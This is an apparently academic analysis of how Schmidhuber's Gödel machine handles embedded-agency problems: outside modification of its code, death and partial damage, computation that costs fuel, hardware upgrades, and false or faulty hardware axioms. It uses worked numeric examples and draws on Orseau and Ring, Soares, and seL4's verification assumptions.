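A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will update its code or give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI, its computable variant and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions "even in principle".

Such a prediction can change the machine's choice. Suppose a machine has a million cycles left and earns 0.1 units per cycle. Halfway through, a technician will install software that earns 0.5 per cycle, provided the machine is still in the laboratory. The searcher has found a rewrite that earns 0.2 per cycle by leaving the laboratory, and it would find no others. Leaving is worth 200,000 units. Staying is worth 50,000 + 250,000 = 300,000, so the machine should stay. But if its axioms imply that only its own instructions can change p, it will calculate that staying is worth 100,000, and it will leave.

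The hardware axioms of Schmidhuber's representative machine describe how the parts of s other than x change, and his example for the instruction pointer refers only to s. That axiom would be false if someone outside the machine could reset the pointer. Rewriting the software does not remove this boundary between the machine and its environment. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clock and x as a reserved interface that even switchprog cannot overwrite.

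The general law has no such restriction. Env is one of the two arguments of F, and the definition does not limit its influence to x. A designer who expects the technician could add the axiom

[service(Env(t)) = 1] → [p(t + 1) = upload(Env(t))],

where "service" is a part of the environment's state that equals 1 when the technician presses a button, and "upload" is the program on the technician's disk. With suitable axioms about the technician, the machine could prove that staying is worth 300,000. So "even in principle" is too strong for the general definition, though it is correct for the representative axioms.

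Schmidhuber also discusses computers whose next state is partly random, and suggests that this may be the most realistic case because all physical hardware makes errors. For example, if a stray particle has a 10^(−15) chance per cycle of flipping a bit of the code, the chance of a flip within 10^12 cycles is about 0.1%. A machine with an axiom stating this error rate predicts that the world may change its code. Random errors are easier to describe than the actions of a technician or a hacker, which may depend on what the machine does.

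Orseau and Ring mention an exception of their own in a footnote. Someone could set up a protocol for outsiders to propose new code to the Gödel machine, possibly with a proof that it is better, and the machine could check the proof and adopt the code. They call this "a restricted form of external modification". It is restricted because the machine can reject the code, whereas the technician in the example doesn't ask for permission. The protocol requires little that is new, since a proposal can arrive through x, where a proof technique can read it.

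If F lets the environment write anywhere in memory, a technician could insert a false theorem into a proof or set switchbit by hand, bypassing the instructions that normally control both. Schmidhuber accepts that no theorem is certain on unreliable hardware and that proof verification has to allow for this, but he does not work out how.

Fallenstein and Soares deal with outside interference more simply. Their formula for expected utility has an extra term, P′(∗) · EU′∗, where P′(∗) is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment is about to break down, and EU′∗ is the expected utility if it does. If a breakdown has a probability of 1% and an expected utility of 0.2, and the agent can otherwise expect 0.7, the total is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.695. This term lets an agent account for the danger without describing what happens to its code. But the agent still needs a value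 for EU′∗, and for a planned upgrade, the whole difficulty is estimating that value correctly.

### A robot that can die

Orseau and Ring describe the agents of earlier theories as immortal. Schmidhuber's example of a robot that needs petrol may seem to answer them, because the environment can end the robot's life, for instance through a fall from a cliff, and the robot can act to make this less likely.

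An agent can predict its own death without being embedded in Orseau and Ring's sense. In an interview with MIRI, Orseau said that an agent in the traditional framework can predict that a falling anvil will "kill" it. Its body, including its sensors and motors, is part of the environment, so it can foresee that it will no longer receive information or reward or be able to act. Orseau considers the traditional framework fairly safe as long as the agent's skull is unbreakable and its brain does not age and is not affected by drugs, heat or other outside influences.

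The robot's death fits this description. Whether the fall stops the hardware or only cuts off all further reward, the sum in the utility function is the same, and the robot never has to predict what a damaged version of its program would do. A partial injury is harder to handle. If the robot survives the fall but loses a tenth of its code, its later actions depend on which tenth it lost, so it can't value that outcome unless its axioms describe how the fall changes p. The example therefore shows that the environment can end the machine's computation, but doesn't show that the environment can alter that computation.

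### Computing that burns fuel

Real computers use electricity and give off heat. According to Orseau and Ring, an embedded agent cannot compute anything without affecting its environment, so calculating the consequences of its actions already changes the world it is calculating about.

In Schmidhuber's definition, the hardware carries out an operation in each cycle that changes the machine's state s and "possibly also" the environment. But he describes only one way the machine can affect the environment, through its outputs, which may influence what the environment does next. His reward axioms can include a penalty for each instruction, but the penalty changes only the machine's score.

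Suppose the robot burns 1 litre of fuel an hour when idle and 1.5 litres when it searches for proofs at full speed. With 6 litres in the tank, it can run for six hours if it idles and four if it searches. A penalty for each instruction would make searching less attractive, but the tank in the model would still last six hours. To predict the robot's lifetime correctly, the axioms must make the fuel level depend on the processor's activity, which is part of s but not of the output y.

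A proof about fuel then has to allow for the fuel used in searching for it, just as a proof about the future has to allow for the time the search takes. A simple bound is often enough. If t₁ is two hours away, at least 6 − 2 × 1.5 = 3 litres will remain at t₁, however much the machine computes until then. The machine doesn't need to calculate exactly how much fuel the search will use or when it will finish, as long as it finishes before t₁.

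### Ten years of building hardware

Orseau and Ring claim that their model has an advantage because its agent can predict and improve the physical device that computes it. In a second footnote, they write that the Gödel machine and the two versions of AIXI can neither predict nor control such effects "using their current definition". But Schmidhuber had already suggested that the Gödel machine might improve its own hardware. His example is a machine that spends ten of its 100 years building faster hardware from materials around it.

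The representative machine can do this if the new hardware is a second computer. The environment axioms describe the materials, and the machine builds the computer through its outputs, then sends it tasks through y and reads the answers through x. The second computer could speed up the proof search. In the earlier example, finding a ten-instruction proof technique could take up to 73 years at a billion steps per second. A computer 1,000 times as fast would take at most 27 days. The old processor would still have to request the proof, rebuild it line by line and call check(), all at its original speed.

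Replacing the old processor is a different matter. Schmidhuber calls F "hardwired", and in his example axiom the instruction pointer rises by exactly one in each cycle unless the program jumps. If a new chip executes two instructions per cycle, this axiom becomes false on the day someone installs it. A more general F could include both chips by making the next state depend on which one is in the socket, a fact about Env:

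- If Env(t) contains the old chip, F carries out one instruction.
- If Env(t) contains the new chip, F carries out two.

F never changes here, but it is now a law of physics for the machine's part of the world, whereas before it described a particular circuit. Schmidhuber's example therefore shows that the machine can plan to use better hardware, and the general law allows it to plan to run on that hardware too. But he does not give axioms for either case.

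### The missing law for the environment

The dispute is hard to settle from the texts because Schmidhuber gives an equation for s and none for Env. A designer could supply the second equation:

Env(t) = G(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)),

where G may be partly random. In the representative machine, G depends only on the output y and on the environment itself, and F lets the environment write only to x. If G can depend on all of s and F on all of Env, the two functions together form a single law for the whole world. That world stores the machine, can modify it and computes it, as space-time embedding requires. Given probabilities for the initial environment, F and G also determine how likely each next memory state is after any history, which is what Orseau and Ring's ρ expresses.

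None of this requires a new utility function, target theorem or proof searcher. Some differences from Orseau and Ring's agents would remain, since a Gödel machine has a definite stretch of memory with a clock and a switchbit. The agent in the Game of Life example can drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear. But most of Orseau and Ring's criticism is about the axioms in Schmidhuber's example, not the Gödel machine in general. "Even in principle" describes the problem less well than Orseau's complaint in the MIRI interview. He said the design was "not sufficiently formalized", which made it difficult to say whether and how it would work.

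The restricted axioms make proofs much easier. In the four-bit machine, one axiom states that the program never changes, and a short proof by induction then gives the state at cycle 1,000,001. If someone outside can alter the program, the proof also needs the premise that nobody does so for a million cycles. If the chance of interference is one in ten million per cycle, that premise has a probability of about 90%, and the machine can prove at most that it will probably be in that state.

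## What follows if the hardware axioms are false

The designer describes a Gödel machine's hardware in its axioms, A, which Schmidhuber calls "a defining parameter" of the machine. The machine can learn about its surroundings from its inputs, but it does not infer from evidence what kind of computer it runs on. A proof technique can read memory and add what it finds to a proof, but it has no instruction for removing an axiom from A when a reading contradicts it. A rewrite can change the axioms, but only after a proof from the old axioms justifies the rewrite.

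Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about hardware. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that covers its C code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program verification*, arguing that deduction can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but can never guarantee how a program performs on a physical machine. Paulson (2025) criticizes this argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. A proof about a program is still useful as long as the hardware behaves as described. But a Gödel machine relies on the hardware description more heavily than seL4 does, because it keeps proving new theorems from that description and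 rewrites itself based on them.

### A processor at half speed

Suppose A states that the processor completes a billion cycles per second, but the processor has overheated and now completes only half a billion. The machine's clock counts cycles, so it cannot show the slowdown. It still goes up by one each cycle, every instruction has its usual effect, and every memory reading agrees with A.

It is 8.00 pm, and under its policy e, the robot is about to leave for the supermarket. The walk takes twenty minutes at either processor speed, and dinner is worth 10 units. The searcher has found a rewrite that first uses 480 billion cycles to plan a better dinner, worth 12 units. The planning uses the whole processor, so the robot cannot walk at the same time. Suppose the searcher would find nothing else useful that evening.

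| | According to A | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent planning | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Arrival at the shop, which closes at 8.30 | 8.28 | 8.36 |
| Value of the rewrite | 12 | 0 |
| Value of waiting | 10 | 10 |

The machine proves the target theorem, carries out the rewrite and loses 10 units. A is consistent, so the theorem's premise is true, but its conclusion is false. If A gives the shop only a 99% chance of being open at 8.28, even finding it closed does not contradict A.

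A time signal from outside could expose the error. Suppose the robot reads a radio clock through its input x twice, 60 billion cycles apart. According to A, the readings should differ by one minute, but they differ by two. An engineer would conclude that the processor is slow and correct the axiom. If A also states that the radio clock is always right, the machine has two contradictory theorems, which is more dangerous than a slow processor.

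### One flipped bit

A fault in memory can produce a contradiction without any outside signal. Suppose bit 500 of the state is 0 at cycle 1, and a hardware axiom states that it never changes, like the program bits of the four-bit machine. At cycle 8,000,000 a cosmic ray turns it into a 1. A proof technique can now take these steps:

1. It proves by induction that bit 500 is 0 at every cycle.
2. It calls state2theorem(500, 500), which reads the bit and adds s[500](9000000) = '1'.
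3. It applies the result of step 1 to cycle 9,000,000 and concludes that the bit was not 1.
4. From "the bit was 1", it derives "the bit was 1 or G", where G is any statement at all.
5. Since the bit was not 1, it derives G.

G can be the target theorem for cycle 10,000,000. check() tests only the form of the last theorem and the time left, so it transfers control to switchprog. switchprog can be any program, including one that fills p with zeros. The same steps would also prove that the rewrite is worse than waiting, but check() does not test for that.

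Such a proof may well be the first the searcher finds, because its length does not depend on the world's complexity. Suppose a five-instruction technique can produce it, the shortest technique for a genuine proof has ten instructions, and each technique runs for 1,000 steps. In the 32-instruction language described earlier, BIOPS needs at most 69 seconds to find the first and up to 73 years to find the second. The shorter technique must also write something into switchprog, and the shortest way is to copy a few arbitrary bits from the scratch area, which would probably wreck the program.

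If a bit flips with probability 10^(−15) per cycle, as in the earlier example, a processor running at a billion cycles per second suffers about 30 flips a year. Many cause no contradiction, because A doesn't determine the value of the bit or no proof technique reads it. But a flip can also change an axiom. Zhang and colleagues note that the text of A lies in memory that the machine can rewrite. If the 3 in Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom is stored as 011, one flip can turn it into 111, which is 7. The altered theory may be consistent, but it more than doubles the value of that input.

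When bit 500 flips, A itself remains consistent, but it contradicts a memory reading. Although Schmidhuber's theorem refers only to A, the machine's proofs also use memory readings, so the theorem needs A to be consistent with every reading the machine makes. Mathematics can't establish this, because it depends on whether the physical computer behaves as the axioms say. Schmidhuber's safeguard in state2theorem rejects bits that might change during the reading, but it doesn't detect a bit that a fault changed earlier.

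If a cosmic ray hits a computer running seL4, the kernel may fail, but its correctness proof is still valid for the model of the system. In a Gödel machine, the fault can corrupt a proof that the machine then relies on to rewrite itself.

### Hardware axioms with probabilities

Schmidhuber suggests handling unreliable hardware by extending the machine's probability calculus to the hardware. A could state that every bit has a 10^(−15) chance of flipping in each cycle, instead of stating that bit 500 never changes. The machine could then prove only that the bit has a probability of about 1 − 9 × 10^(−9) of being 0 at cycle 9,000,000. A reading of 1 would be very unlikely but would not contradict A, so the five-step proof would fail.

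The state2theorem instruction may also misread the bit, so it has to be changed to add a theorem about the value it reported rather than the bit's actual value. Suppose it reports the wrong value once in 100 million readings. A reading of 1 could then come from a flipped bit, with a probability of 9 × 10^(−9), or from a misreading, with a probability of 10 × 10^(−9), so the chance that the bit has flipped is 9/19, or about 47%. A second reading of 1 makes a flip almost certain, if reading errors are independent.

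Including an error rate for bits doesn't correct the mistake about the processor's speed. The distributions in M now have to describe the computer as well as the environment. If they all set the computer's speed at a billion cycles per second, the robot still proves the false theorem about dinner.

M also has to represent how faults are correlated. Suppose every distribution in M treats flips as independent, and the machine keeps two copies of an important bit. A then implies that the chance of both flipping within a million cycles is about 10^(−18). But a dip in the power supply can flip both at once, with a probability of 10^(−6), so the true risk is a trillion times higher. A rewrite that gains 1 unit but loses 10 million if both copies fail looks worthwhile under A, even though it loses 9 units on average.

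The designer could make the set M large enough to be safe, for instance by including all computable distributions. M could then cover worlds that contain a Gödel machine, because the machine is itself an ordinary computer program. AIXI's set excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI is not computable even in the weaker sense that it requires of its environments. But a Gödel machine with such a large M can hardly ever prove a target theorem if the theorem has to hold for every distribution in M. For any rewrite, M contains a distribution under which the computer breaks down as soon as the rewrite starts.

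The designer can avoid this by assigning weights to the distributions. If half speed has probability p, planning a better dinner is worth 12(1 − p) units, which is more than 10 when p is below 1/6. The machine can then choose sensibly, but its theorem guarantees only that the rewrite is better under those weights.

Random hardware faults also make it easy to define utility wrongly. If a stray particle can set switchbit, the bit has some chance of being 1 even if the machine would never set it. A designer might therefore value a rewrite by averaging over the cases in which the bit is 1. Demski and Garrabrant show how this method can fail, using the example of an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent always turns left because it expects turning right to come with the many other bad effects of damaged circuits.

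For example, a rewrite may be worth 100 on sound hardware, while waiting is worth 90. If nine in ten of the faults that set switchbit also erase the program and leave a value of 0, the average over all of those faults is 10, so the machine rejects a good rewrite. Schmidhuber's substitution avoids this mistake because it changes only switchbit.

### Faults in the proof checker

The instructions that build and check proofs run on the same unreliable hardware. A fault in apply-rule can add a line that does not follow from earlier ones. A fault in the instruction pointer can send the processor to switchprog without any proof. Schmidhuber's statement that only check() can call switchprog is true only if the computer follows F exactly.

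The axioms can include hardware faults as possible events. If checking a proof takes a billion cycles, and the chance of a relevant fault is 10^(−15) per cycle, about one check in a million goes wrong. If faults are independent, two checks of the same proof both go wrong about once in a trillion. The utility function can include the losses these faults cause.

But the proof that the risk is one in a trillion has to pass through the same checker, and a fault could have produced it. To trust the figure, the designer needs evidence from outside the machine, such as tests of the chip. Repeating the check also doesn't help against a design flaw, because a multiplier that gets one particular product wrong will get it wrong both times.

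seL4's developers list the correctness of their prover as a separate assumption. They can have a small independent program check the proof again, and it can run on a different computer. A Gödel machine could send its proofs to a second computer too, but its own hardware would still have to act on the answer.

The statistical version of the Gödel machine keeps its evaluator in a protected layer that proposed changes cannot rewrite. Wu and colleagues limit the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. If the limit is 5%, the k-th test may have an error probability of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.8% for the second. These probabilities add up to no more than 5%, however many tests are run. This limit holds only if the protected layer runs correctly. If hardware faults made it accept a bad change once in 10,000 tests, 1,000 tests could add almost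 10 percentage points to the risk.

### Learning which universe contains the machine

Instead of relying on fixed hardware axioms, a designer could try to have the machine learn what it runs on. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks how an agent could infer the universe that contains and computes it. He starts from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor weights possible worlds as AIXI does and discards those that make a wrong prediction. Like AIXI, it is outside the world it predicts and needs unlimited computing power.

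Limiting the predictor's computing power doesn't let it model itself as part of the world. Suppose it considers only universes that take at most t steps to compute each turn. The predictor needs more than t steps to run through all of them, so any universe that contains it also takes more than t steps to compute. It therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. A Gödel machine can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to simulate a universe to reason about it, and even a short axiom can describe a process that the machine could never run.

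Soares lists three open questions about this kind of learning:

- Which universes contain a given program, and what does "contain" mean?
- How should one score the program's predictions when the universe can alter the program?
- How much weight should each possible universe have at the start?

The designer of a Gödel machine specifies in its axioms which bits belong to the machine and how they change. The machine therefore never has to work out which part of the world it is, but it also can't discover that the designer described it wrongly.

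Soares's Heating Up game shows how much a false hardware axiom can matter. A box allows an agent to take one prize. The agent could break the box open and take all ten by completing a very long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Suppose the box tolerates a rise of 30 degrees. According to A, the calculation heats the processor by 20 degrees, but the true figure is 40. The Gödel machine proves that it should go for all ten prizes, and gets none. An agent that learns could first try a tenth of the calculation away from the box. If it measured a rise of 4 degrees instead of the expected 2, it could take the single prize.

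A Gödel machine can learn in this way too, if its axioms give weights to several possibilities instead of asserting one. Suppose A assigns 10% probability to half speed and 90% to full speed, and includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the radio clock shows twice the true interval. Readings that differ by two minutes instead of one, which contradicted the fixed axiom, now raise the probability of half speed to about 99%. Planning a better dinner is then worth only about 0.1 units, so the robot leaves at once.

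In exchange, the machine can no longer prove how fast its processor runs or that a rewrite will finish in time. It can prove only what is best given the weights it assigns to the possibilities and the evidence so far. Even this depends on a good list of possibilities. If the processor runs at a third of its normal speed and the list contains only full and half speed, no amount of evidence will lead the machine to the right speed. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when a learner's hypotheses don't include the true world, the learner's probabilities may oscillate forever and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad.

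Existing theories of agents that learn about themselves don't yet solve this problem. Wyeth and Hutter discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they don't know how it would treat recursive self-improvement. Reflective AIXI also assumes unlimited computing power, so it has no reason to learn how fast its processor runs.
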